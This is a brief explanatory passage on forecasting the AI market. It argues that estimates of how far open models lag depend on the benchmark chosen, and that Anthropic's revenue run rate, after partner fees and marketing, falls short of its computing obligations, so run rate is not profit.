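How far open models appear to lag depends on the benchmark, so a forecast should not rely on only one. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on one test but got only about half of Astra's score on another. A buyer should use the test closest to its own work, and a forecaster should use a broad index along with at least one private test.

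People also mistake a run rate for profit. Anthropic has a run rate of $81 billion and owes $70.7 billion for computing power in the year to September 2027. About a fifth of its revenue goes on partner fees and marketing, which would leave about $65 billion before salaries, less than it owes for computing power. Anthropic can make up the difference from its cash or from further growth. A forecaster who treats the whole run rate as available money will overestimate how many such companies the market can support.
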